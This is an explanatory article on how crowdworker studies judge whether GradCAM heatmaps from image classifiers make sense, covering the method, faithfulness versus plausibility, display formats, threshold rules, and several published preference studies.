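# How crowdworker studies test whether a classifier's GradCAM heatmaps make sense to people

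## What a GradCAM heatmap shows and why people are asked to judge it

GradCAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) shows which parts of an image counted toward a classifier's answer. It produces a heatmap that scores each location in the image by how much it counted. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, a large family of image classifiers. GradCAM remains among the most popular tools of its kind.

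Researchers use these heatmaps both to inspect individual classifiers and to compare them. Two classifiers can do equally well on a set of test images and still use different evidence. For example, one may tell nurses from doctors by their uniforms and the other by their hairstyles. The labels in the data don't record which evidence is sensible, so researchers show the heatmaps to people, usually crowdworkers (people paid per small task on an online platform), and ask which one makes more sense. How much the answer reveals about a classifier depends on what the heatmap measures.

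### From class score to heatmap

An image classifier uses an image's pixels to compute a number, the class score, for each class it has learned ("cat", "boat"). The class with the highest score is its answer. A convolutional network first computes feature maps, which are small grids of numbers. Each feature map belongs to one learned pattern, and a high number in a cell means that the pattern is strongly present in that part of the image. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, while late layers detect things like wheels or ears. In VGG-16, a classifier common in this literature, the last convolutional layer produces grids of 14 by 14 cells. GradCAM usually uses this layer because the layers after it combine all the grids into class scores and lose the spatial layout.

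Call the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \ldots$ and the score for class $c$ (before the network converts scores into probabilities) $y^c$. GradCAM starts with the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map. The gradient is a rate: how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. GradCAM then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map, which leaves one weight for the whole map:

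$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{g^k_{11} + g^k_{12} + \cdots}{Z}, \qquad g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$. A positive weight means that, on average, more of pattern $k$ raises the score for class $c$. Next, GradCAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero (the function ReLU does this last part):

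$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In a toy classifier with only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, the gradients for the class "boat" are 2, 1, 0 and 1 in the first map, so that map's weight is their average, 1. The gradients in the second map are −1, 0, 0 and −1, so its weight is −0.5.

| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient, map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient, map 2 | 1 × map 1 − 0.5 × map 2 | Negatives removed |
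| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The heatmap for "boat" peaks at the top left and has a patch a quarter as strong at the bottom left. Finally, software prepares the heatmap for display by rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 and stretching the grid to the size of the photograph, filling in the values between cells. In *Less Is More*, for example, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) stretch it to 224 by 224 pixels and lay it over the photograph in colours from blue (least important) to red (most important).

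Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative cells in the heatmap probably belong to other objects in the image, so GradCAM removes them. Leaving them in raised the error rate for locating objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 59.65% to 74.98%.

The heatmap looks like a soft blob because of the stretching. On a 224-pixel image, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, and interpolation smooths the heatmap without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this coarseness is why their heatmaps missed the thin frames of bicycles. ResNet-50, another common classifier, ends in a 7 by 7 grid at the same image size, so its blobs are even coarser, regardless of what evidence it uses.

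The heatmap also depends on the class. Suppose the toy classifier's two weights for "lighthouse" are −0.5 and 1. With the same feature maps as before, the weighted sums are now −2, 1.5, 1 and 4, so the peak moves to the bottom right. GradCAM can produce a heatmap for any class, even one the classifier doesn't predict. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the animals. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a sensible heatmap for "cat" doesn't show that the classifier would predict "cat". A study therefore has to fix the class before comparing heatmaps. A common choice is to use only images that every classifier in the comparison gets right.

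The choice of layer has a similar effect. When the same team applied GradCAM to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet (an older and weaker classifier), the heatmaps became steadily worse at locating the object.

### The same answer from different evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish nurses from doctors, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. The classifier did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time, and its heatmaps were strongest on faces and hair. The team then added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping its size the same, and the retrained classifier reached 90% on a more balanced test set. Both classifiers correctly labelled one picture of a nurse, but the first classifier's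 heatmap highlighted the face, while the retrained classifier's highlighted the short sleeves.

Two classifiers can choose the same class for an image but produce different heatmaps, because many combinations of feature maps and weights can give that class the highest score. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) measured how far heatmaps diverge in six pretrained networks. The networks were fitted to predict ratings, not classes, and the ratings measured how authentic people find AI-generated images. Across ten retrainings of the same network, GradCAM heatmaps correlated at 0.78 to 0.99 on average. The correlations were much lower between different networks, even those that predicted about equally well. The high agreement within a network is less impressive because each retraining changed only the final layers, but the disagreement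 between networks is harder to explain.

The nurse example also shows what people can add to automatic scores. An automatic score can measure how much of a heatmap falls on the labelled object, or whether its peak does (the pointing game). But the face and the sleeves are both on the person, so the two classifiers could get similar scores, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what makes someone a nurse.

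### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies directly to heatmaps. A heatmap is plausible if it looks sensible to people and faithful if it marks what the classifier used.

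In the Waterbirds benchmark, a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images have water behind them and most landbirds have land, so a classifier can label most of these images correctly from the background alone. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to avoid such shortcuts. The GradCAM heatmaps fall on the background for the ordinary classifier and on the bird for the other. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) also reports heatmaps on the background for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, both when its answers are correct and when they are wrong. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows a similar contrast between three training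 methods. In all three papers, the researchers identified the pattern by eye while presenting their own training method, so these are illustrations more than measurements.

If a classifier identifies a duck by the pond around it, an accurate heatmap will cover the pond and skip the duck. Most people would call that heatmap wrong, even though the fault is in the classifier. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023) makes the general point that when a model's decision is biased, a correct explanation method will probably give implausible explanations. This can happen even without a benchmark designed to show it. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found GradCAM heatmaps that highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

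An implausible heatmap can therefore be the finding that someone comparing classifiers is looking for. But crowdworkers see only the heatmap. If they prefer classifier A's heatmap to classifier B's, A may be using better evidence, or GradCAM may make A's evidence look more plausible than B's, and the votes would be the same in both cases. A preference for one classifier's heatmap is evidence about that classifier only to the extent that the heatmap is faithful. Collecting more votes will not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

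### How faithful GradCAM is

The heatmap in the toy example is wrong at the bottom left. Both gradients there are zero, so if the toy classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the cells, nothing in that corner affects the score for "boat". The heatmap highlights the corner anyway because the averaging step gives every cell of map 1 a weight of 1, including the one cell where the true weight is 0. Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this flaw in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps. In the toy example that gives 8, 1, 0 and −4, the actual contributions of the four cells. They proved that HiResCAM marks exactly the locations that raise the score in any network that ends in a single fully connected layer (a layer that computes each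 score as a weighted sum of all its inputs).

The flaw does not affect a large group of networks that includes ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. These networks average each feature map over all its cells just before the final layer. Every cell of a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and GradCAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. The ResNet-50 heatmaps from Waterbirds are therefore fairly reliable in this respect. VGG-16 and AlexNet, the networks in GradCAM's own human studies, do not average their feature maps this way, so their heatmaps can have the flaw. This makes it awkward to compare a VGG with a ResNet, since only the ResNet's heatmap is guaranteed to be free of it.

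Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether GradCAM highlights parts of an image that a classifier cannot use. They built a VGG-type classifier and permanently cut the connections through which the bottom 24% of the image, the "invisible" part, could influence the answer. The classifier still had the right class among its top five answers for 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4% without the cut. They then gave it images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the invisible part. On a scale from 0 (no heat in the invisible part) to 100 (all the heat there), GradCAM averaged 22.7 on one set of images and 21.6 on another. This shows that GradCAM can highlight an animal that had no effect on the answer, but the figures do not estimate its usual error, because few classifiers ignore a fixed strip of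 every image.

HiResCAM scored 0 on the same test, but it also left 61% of the image blank when only 24% could not affect the classifier's output. Each cell in a late layer depends on a wide patch of pixels, so even a method that measures each cell's contribution exactly can show only roughly which pixels mattered.

Selvaraju and colleagues had checked faithfulness in another way, by covering one patch of an image at a time and recording how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between those changes and the GradCAM heatmap was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GradCAM did better than three other methods, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220, but its correlation was still low enough that many of its heatmaps could mislead.

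GradCAM's errors may also make the classifier look better than it is. Draelos and Carin used a ResNet variant without the averaging layer, so that GradCAM and HiResCAM could produce different heatmaps, and showed crowdworkers the two side by side for 250 pairs of image and class. Among other things, they asked which highlight was more focused on the named object. GradCAM got more votes in 18 of the 20 classes; for sofas the split was 80% to 13%. Both heatmaps came from the same classifier, so the difference was due to the method alone, and GradCAM is the less faithful of the two. Workers were judging focus, which is narrower than whether a heatmap makes sense, but most people would presumably say that a highlight squarely on the sofa makes sense.

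Randomisation checks are less demanding. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a classifier's heatmaps should change if someone destroys what it has learned. In one test they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and in another they trained the classifier on shuffled labels. GradCAM's heatmaps changed in both tests, so the team counts it as passing, although on one measure of visual similarity it scored like the methods that failed. Guided GradCAM, the variant that GradCAM's inventors showed to crowdworkers, looks sharper because it multiplies the heatmap by a second, pixel-level map. It failed because its output stayed almost the same. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) later found that GradCAM's heatmaps degraded strongly under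 randomisation, which counts as a pass, while those of the other methods it tested did not. Passing rules out a heatmap that is unrelated to the classifier, but it does not establish that the heatmap highlights the right place. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the method they found highlighting invisible animals had passed.

### How researchers put the question to crowdworkers

Researchers run most of these studies on crowdwork platforms, of which Amazon Mechanical Turk is the best known. A researcher splits the study into short tasks, often one question about one image, writes the instructions and sets a price per task. Workers choose tasks from a list and submit answers. The researcher then approves or rejects each submission, and workers aren't paid for rejected ones. The platform records the share of each worker's past work that was approved, and researchers can require a minimum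 approval rate. Merkle and colleagues admitted only workers above 90%. This rate is a loose guide to whether someone will look carefully at a heatmap.

Crowdworkers appeal to researchers because they can supply many judgments. Merkle and colleagues collected 37,500 completed tasks, with five people answering each question. But large totals can come from a small number of people. Draelos and Carin gathered 3,750 answers across their three questions from 42 workers, an average of about 89 each.

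People in these studies do one of three tasks. In the first, they choose between heatmaps or rate them. Merkle and colleagues, for example, placed the heatmaps of two versions of a classifier on either side of the photograph and asked which algorithm was more reasonable. In the second, people see only the evidence region, the part of the image where the heatmap exceeds a threshold set by the researcher, and name the class, so each answer is right or wrong. In the third, people use the heatmap to make a decision, such as whether to trust the classifier's answer, and the researcher measures how well they do. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that good decisions do not establish faithfulness either, because people will decide better whenever plausible explanations happen to accompany correct answers, whatever the model actually used.

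## How a heatmap is turned into a region that people can see

A GradCAM heatmap is a grid of numbers that a researcher turns into a picture for crowdworkers to judge. The researcher chooses a display format and, for many formats, a threshold that separates the evidence region from the rest of the image. These choices can change which of two classifiers people prefer, even though they don't change the classifiers or their heatmaps.

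### Display formats

The most common format is the colour overlay. Software gives each heatmap value a colour and blends the colours with the photograph. Merkle and colleagues used an opacity of 0.4, so each pixel on the screen was 40% heatmap colour and 60% photograph. A higher opacity makes the heatmap easier to read and the object harder to recognise. An overlay needs no threshold because it shows every heatmap value. It also shows the whole photograph, so it is useless for asking people what the evidence region contains.

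An outline is a curve around the places where the heatmap reaches a chosen value. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) drew five nested outlines per heatmap, like the height lines on a map. Outlines don't change the photograph's colours, but participants reported more mental effort with them (5.6 on average) than with colour heatmaps (4.97).

An occlusion map hides everything outside the evidence region. Merkle and colleagues hid 90% of the pixels, a figure they chose after looking at examples with different amounts hidden. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the remaining 10% is about 5,000 pixels, roughly the area of 20 cells in VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid. The map doesn't show differences in importance within the region, so a pixel just above the cutoff looks as important as the pixel with the highest heatmap value.

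A heatmap can also be applied to the photograph without a threshold. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a variant of GradCAM, multiplied the photograph by the heatmap, so that the image fades to black as the heatmap's values fall. However, a viewer can't easily tell whether an area is dark because the photograph is dark there or because the heatmap's values are low.

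Researchers who hide part of an image also have to decide what to put there. A black surround has a hard edge whose shape can be a clue. The experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) instead used a phase-scrambled background, which keeps the general texture of an image but destroys its shapes. The photographs were in greyscale, which helped the background blend in and kept people from using colour as a shortcut.

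### Three threshold rules

Outlines and occlusion maps need a threshold, and researchers can set it in several ways:

- A fraction of the maximum. The region contains every location whose value is at least some share of the heatmap's highest value. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% when they tested how well GradCAM locates objects, and then drew a box around the largest connected piece. They chose this figure for drawing boxes, which is a different job from showing evidence to people.
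- A fixed share of the image area, such as the hottest 10% of pixels in Merkle and colleagues' occlusion maps.
- A fixed share of the total heat. Starting from the hottest location, the software adds locations until together they hold, for example, half of the sum of all values.

Suppose two classifiers label the same photograph correctly, and each heatmap has 16 cells. Classifier A's heatmap has values of 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 in four cells and 0.05 in the other twelve. Classifier B's has values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in six cells and 0.2 in the other ten.

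| Rule | Cells kept for A | Cells kept for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 15% of the maximum | 3 | 16 |
| At least 50% of the maximum | 1 | 6 |
| Hottest quarter of the area | 4 | 4 |
| Half of the total heat | 2 | 4 |

For the last row, A's values total 2.4, and its two hottest cells total 1.4, which is more than half. B's values total 6.5, and it takes the four hottest cells (3.4 in total) to pass half of that, 3.25.

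If crowdworkers have to name the object from an occlusion map, a threshold of 15% of the maximum shows them the entire photograph for B and three cells for A, so B will almost certainly win, wherever its heat lies. If they are asked instead which region is more focused, A will win on the same pictures. At 50%, A's region is a single cell, which may be too small for anyone to recognise. In all of these cases, the thresholding rule can determine the winner because it sets the size of the regions.

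Real heatmaps show the same sensitivity. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their variant with GradCAM on one classifier by measuring how well the thresholded heatmaps matched hand-drawn boxes around objects. With a threshold of zero, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.34 for their variant and 0.33 for GradCAM. At 0.25 they were 0.38 and 0.28, and at 0.5 they were 0.28 and 0.16. The gap grew from 0.01 to 0.12 although the heatmaps stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to GradCAM's heatmaps generally having lower values on the object, so a higher threshold removes more of them. This study compared methods using an automatic score, but the choice of threshold would also affect a comparison of two classifiers whose heatmaps differ in the same way.

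### Equal areas

Giving every region the same area prevents any method from gaining an advantage by revealing more of the photograph. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, did this in a study with 43 participants that compared four heatmap methods. Their own method, MorphoSHAP, scores whole shapes in the image instead of single pixels, and they used the most important shape in each image as the evidence region. For GradCAM and the two other methods, they added pixels, hottest first, until the area exactly matched that shape's.

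Matching regions by area doesn't remove every advantage. MorphoSHAP's shape set the area for every image, which suited MorphoSHAP but might have cut the other methods' regions at an awkward point. A region that follows an object's edges may also reveal the object by its silhouette, which a GradCAM blob of equal area can't do. Comparing two classifiers with the same GradCAM procedure mostly avoids the silhouette problem, and using a fixed percentage of the image avoids letting one method's shape set the area.

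Making the regions equal in area also hides how concentrated each heatmap was. In the 16-cell example, A's four cells hold 75% of its heat and B's four hold 52%. A's region includes a cell with only a tenth of A's peak value, while B's region leaves out two cells with values of 0.6 and 0.5. People who see the two regions can judge whether each classifier's highest-ranked places make sense, but they can't see that B's evidence was spread much more widely. If B's weakness is that it also uses a lot of background, an equal-area test could miss it.

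The total-heat rule keeps some of this information, because a spread-out heatmap gets a larger region. But it is sensitive to faint heat. B's ten cells at 0.2 contribute almost a third of its total, and without them, three cells would have reached half.

### Rescaling

Software usually rescales each heatmap to its own maximum before it applies colours or a threshold. If a classifier C had values one tenth of B's in every cell, its picture after rescaling would be identical to B's, and all the rules in the table would select the same cells for both. Crowdworkers therefore can't tell strong evidence from weak, and a bright red patch means only that this was the hottest place in that heatmap.

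Scaling each heatmap separately is defensible when comparing classifiers, because the class scores that GradCAM starts from have no common unit across networks. On a shared colour scale, a network with generally larger numbers would look as if it had more evidence. Separate scaling is a bigger problem within one classifier, where it makes a faint heatmap for one photograph look as bright as a strong one for another.

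The form of rescaling also affects the region. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used min-max rescaling, which first subtracts the lowest value, so that every heatmap runs from 0 to 1. In the example, this turns B's ten cells of 0.2 into zeros. At 15% of the maximum, B then keeps 6 cells instead of 16, while A still keeps 3. The two forms give the same result when a heatmap already contains a zero, which is common in GradCAM because it replaces negative values with zero. But a 15% threshold doesn't fully specify the regions unless the paper also reports how the heatmaps were rescaled.

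### What happens to people's answers

A pre-study by Merkle and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that the format matters for comparing classifiers. They were studying pruning, which removes the less important parameters of a network and retrains what is left. They compared an unpruned VGG-16 with a version half its size and with a version compressed 32-fold, on 500 photographs that all three classified correctly. Crowdworkers chose the more reasonable of two networks or said that both were equally reasonable. The team ran the comparison once with overlays and once with occlusion maps, and collected 2,500 answers for each combination of network pair and format.

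| Unpruned network against | "Equally reasonable", overlays | "Equally reasonable", occlusion maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-size network | 38.7% | 53.7% |
| 32-fold compression | 13.2% | 26.4% |

Merkle and colleagues concluded that overlays are better suited to comparing classifiers, and they dropped occlusion maps from their next preference experiment. But their results give no sign that overlays were better at revealing which network people favoured. Among people who chose a side, the same network led in both formats, by slightly more with occlusion maps. If ties count as zero, the leader's margin over all answers was 4.2 percentage points with overlays and 4.6 with occlusion maps in the first comparison, and 5.0 and 6.2 in the second. These differences between formats are small enough to be chance. People chose a side more often with overlays, but the additional choices seem to have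 split about evenly between the networks.

Workers also agreed with each other more when they saw occlusion maps. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.24 for occlusion maps and 0.13 for overlays. Merkle and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to more people answering "equally reasonable", so it isn't evidence that occlusion maps help workers tell heatmaps apart, either.

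It is harder to say why the ties increased, because the two formats differ in several ways at once. The occlusion maps equalised the area, removed the gradations and hid the rest of the photograph, and any of these changes could make two classifiers look more alike. My tentative guess, based only on the design, is that the first two mattered most, because they remove the differences in spread and intensity that remain visible in an overlay.

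Zhao and colleagues separated format from threshold more carefully. They picked doubtful GradCAM heatmaps from a single ResNet-50, in which the heat covered too much of the object's surroundings, too little of the object, or only part of each. They split ninety people evenly among three formats: colour heatmaps, outlines, and binary masks, which show only the pixels above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one heatmap at nine settings and selected all the versions that faithfully captured the object. The settings were thresholds for masks and outlines, and colour ranges for colour heatmaps. A colour range fixes the values at which the colours start and stop changing.

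The format made little difference when the heatmap matched the object poorly. As the match improved, people accepted more versions, but the increase was about twice as steep for colour heatmaps and outlines as for masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine colour versions, while another accepted only three of the nine masks made from the same heatmap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first person could ignore the faint heat around the bear and overlook a dim patch across its waist, where the masks cut the bear in two.

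People also tolerated too much heat better than too little. On average, they accepted 3.59 of nine versions when the heatmap covered more than the object and 2.41 when it covered less. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, found that people rating GradCAM heatmaps were likewise harsher about missing parts of the object than about extra background. A threshold that gives one classifier larger regions may therefore help it even when people can see the whole photograph.

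The best threshold depended on the heatmap. People preferred low thresholds for heatmaps that covered too little, because a low threshold enlarges the region, and higher ones for heatmaps that covered too much. With colour heatmaps, the value at which the colours started mattered most. The choice of threshold can therefore bias a comparison between classifiers. If classifier A's heatmaps cover too little and classifier B's cover too much, a low threshold makes A look better, while a high one does the same for B.

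Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to other crowdworker studies. Participants judged whether the heat matched an object, which is a narrower question than whether the evidence makes sense. They also saw nine versions side by side, because answers in early trials that showed one version at a time varied a lot and depended strongly on the order. Most crowdworker studies show only one setting, so their answers may be noisier.

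The texture of a heatmap may also matter. Mohseni and colleagues had people rate GradCAM's smooth heatmaps and the blocky ones from LIME, another explanation method, for the same images and classifier. People rated LIME's heatmaps lower, and the team's automatic score did not account for the difference. This only suggests that texture matters, because the two methods also highlight different places. Heatmaps from a network that ends in a 7 by 7 grid will also differ in texture from those of a network that ends in a 14 by 14 grid, and people might respond to that difference instead of to the evidence.

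### Scoring without a threshold

Mohseni and colleagues compare the full heatmap, without a threshold, to a graded map of what people consider important. Ten crowdworkers per image drew around the areas that best explained the object. The researchers stacked the drawings, so that places chosen by more people got higher values, and trimmed the result to the object's true outline. They then scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and measured the error as the average absolute difference per pixel, which is 0 for identical maps.

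In a test of the score, 200 crowdworkers used a scale of 1 to 10 to rate a VGG-19's GradCAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. The score's correlation with their ratings was 0.428. With a plain object mask, which counts every part of the animal equally, the correlation was only 0.268. People evidently care about some parts more than others (they often marked faces), and the graded map captures some of that. But a correlation of 0.428 leaves more than four fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained, so the score is a poor substitute for asking people.

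The size of the marked region still affects the comparison when there is no threshold. Suppose all ten annotators mark the same two cells of the 16-cell example, and these are the two hottest cells in both heatmaps. With both heatmaps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A's average error is 0.06 and B's is 0.15, so A scores better. If the annotators instead mark six cells, again the hottest in both, A's error is 0.27 and B's is 0.12, so B scores better. At least the size now depends on what the annotators see as the object rather than on a threshold the researcher picked.

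This method is practical because people draw the maps once, and researchers can then score any number of classifiers against them. But trimming to the object counts all background heat as an error, so a classifier would lose points for using sensible context, such as the rails under a train.

### Testing several thresholds

A more general remedy is to show people regions of several sizes and check whether the result holds. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) used regions covering 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 and 60% of the pixels. The steps grew larger on the principle that people notice relative changes more than absolute ones. The study's 62 crowdworkers looked at partly hidden faces and answered "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

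With 6% of the pixels visible, people named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 trials and answered "I don't know" in the rest. At 60%, everyone named one. The three heatmap methods in the study, none of them GradCAM, differed most when the regions were small. Between 6% and 15%, people were almost twice as likely to name an emotion with the best method as with the worst. A study that used only the 60% regions would have missed this difference.

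Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, turned the series of sizes into a single score. Crowdworkers first saw the most important 5% of the pixels and chose from a list of labels. After a wrong answer or "I don't know", the software revealed more pixels, until the worker got it right or had seen the full image. Plotting the share of correct answers against the share of visible pixels gives a curve, and the area under it is the score:

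$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1})}{2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of pixels visible at step $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of workers who answer correctly at that step. A higher score means that people recognise the object from less of the image.

The single score can understate a real difference between classifiers. Suppose that when workers see 10% of the pixels, 50% of them are right for classifier A and 20% for classifier B, and that everyone is right for both once at least 50% of the pixels are visible. If accuracy starts at zero and follows straight lines between these points, the scores are 0.825 and 0.75. The gap of 30 percentage points at 10% of the pixels shrinks to 0.075 because the score averages over all sizes, including the upper half of the range, where everyone is right for both classifiers. The curve is therefore worth reporting along with the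 score. Lu and colleagues' procedure also tells workers when an answer is wrong, which lets them rule out labels, so some later correct answers may owe more to elimination than to the newly visible pixels.

Testing several region sizes takes many more trials than testing one. Biessmann and Refiano used only ten photographs, but with three methods and ten sizes, each person had to answer 300 times. They kept this to about ten minutes by making each judgment very quick. Lu and colleagues needed about 3,200 crowdworkers to get ten evaluations for each of 6,250 combinations of image and method. A naming study with two classifiers, 500 photographs and five answers per picture requires 5,000 answers for one threshold and 25,000 for five.

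Someone who has recognised a photograph at 60% will still know what it is at 5%, so researchers can't show the same worker different sizes in any order. Both teams therefore always went from small regions to large ones. The answers at different sizes then depend on each other, because a worker who recognises the object early still knows what it is at every later step. Independent answers require different people for each size of the same photograph, so researchers must recruit more workers or use fewer photographs.

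## Studies in which people choose between two classifiers' heatmaps

The most direct way to find out which of two classifiers has the more sensible heatmaps is to show people both and ask. In some studies people pick one of the two. In others they mark a point on a scale between them, or rate each heatmap separately. None of these questions has a correct answer, so the studies measure only which classifier's heatmaps the participants preferred on the images they saw.

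What we can learn about two classifiers from people's preference for one's heatmaps depends a good deal on how the classifiers came to differ. The researchers may have picked one because it was already known to be more accurate, trained it to produce better heatmaps, removed most of its parameters, or made it more resistant to adversarial attacks.

### A pair with a known winner

Selvaraju and colleagues ran a preference test on two classifiers, already knowing which was better. They had adapted AlexNet and VGG-16 to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. On these photographs, VGG-16 scored 79.09 and AlexNet 69.20 in mean average precision, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. The team used only photographs that both networks labelled correctly, so workers couldn't favour VGG-16 for making fewer mistakes.

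For each photograph, workers saw the name of the predicted object and two visualisations, one from AlexNet and one from VGG-16, in random order. They then rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable), with +1 meaning that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable. The 54 workers favoured VGG-16, with an average rating of 1.27 when the visualisations used Guided GradCAM and 1.00 when they used Guided Backpropagation, the method that supplies the pixel-level detail in Guided GradCAM.

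Because the team already knew which network was more accurate, the study tested the method as well as the networks. If people couldn't pick out a network with a ten-point advantage in accuracy, there would be little reason to trust their preferences between networks closer in accuracy. But the study compared only one pair of networks, and people could also have preferred the better one for reasons unrelated to how it distinguished between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Guided Backpropagation maps look nearly the same whichever class they are supposed to explain. The maps therefore contain little information about why a network classified an image as "cat" rather than "dog", yet VGG-16 got most of its lead from them alone.

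Workers were probably responding to something else in VGG-16's pictures, quite possibly their sharpness. AlexNet's first layer samples the image much more coarsely than VGG-16's, so AlexNet's pixel-level maps could look rougher whatever evidence it uses. The study can't show whether workers preferred VGG-16's pictures for their better evidence or their finer detail.

The workers never saw plain GradCAM heatmaps, which have no fine detail and so would remove any advantage from sharp edges. They saw Guided GradCAM, which failed the randomisation checks that plain GradCAM passed, so they based their preference on the less trustworthy of the two maps.

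### Networks trained to have better heatmaps

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, compared two networks with the same architecture, which removes the problem of differing resolution. Both were ResNet-50 networks that learned ten classes, such as horses and skateboards, from about 25,000 photographs in MSCOCO, a collection with hand-drawn object outlines. One had ordinary training. The other had extra guidance on every fifth pass through the photographs:

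1. The software computed the GradCAM heatmap for the correct class and checked whether its peak fell on the labelled object.
2. If it did, the software kept the parts of the network's last feature maps where the heatmap was above zero and blanked out the rest.
3. If it didn't, the software blanked out everything outside the object's outline.

The guided network therefore had to learn to classify from the object at least some of the time. The two networks were about equally accurate on new photographs, at 62.04% for the guided one and 61.87% for the ordinary one.

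The team then showed crowdworkers a photograph with both networks' heatmaps, in random order, and asked which was the better explanation for the presence of the named object. Workers had to choose one, and they saw no examples of good or bad heatmaps beforehand because the team didn't want to influence their idea of an explanation. Ten workers judged each of the 1,321 photographs, and 190 people cast 13,210 votes in total.

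Most workers preferred the guided network's heatmap on 887 photographs and the ordinary network's on 209, and they split five to five on the other 225. The guided network was therefore preferred on 67% of all the photographs and 81% of those without a tie. These margins are large for a study of this kind, but the study used only the 1,321 photographs on which the guided network had already done better in the pointing game, which checks whether the heatmap's peak falls on the labelled object.

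The guided network won 81% of the photographs with a winner, but this covers only the photographs the study selected. Each network classified about 9,900 of the 16,000 available photographs correctly, and the study left out about 8,600 of these. If people had no preference on the omitted photographs, and ties were as common there as in the study, the guided network would win about 54% of all the photographs with a winner. The true figure is unknown and could be lower, because the ordinary network may have had the better heatmap on some of the photographs that people never saw.

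The study is a good measure of how often people agree with the pointing game when it scores the two networks' heatmaps differently. People agreed with it on two thirds of the photographs and disagreed outright on 16%. These figures are useful to anyone who wants to replace workers with an automatic score, but they don't establish which network people prefer overall.

Using GradCAM to judge a network is also a problem when GradCAM guided its training, because the training could have changed the heatmaps more than the evidence the network uses. Zunino and colleagues compared the two networks without heatmaps by measuring their accuracy on six other kinds of picture, including sketches, paintings and clip art, where the usual backgrounds are often missing. The guided network's accuracy was on average 2.56% higher in relative terms. A network that relies more on objects should do better on such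 pictures, so the gain suggests that the training did change that evidence, though not by much.

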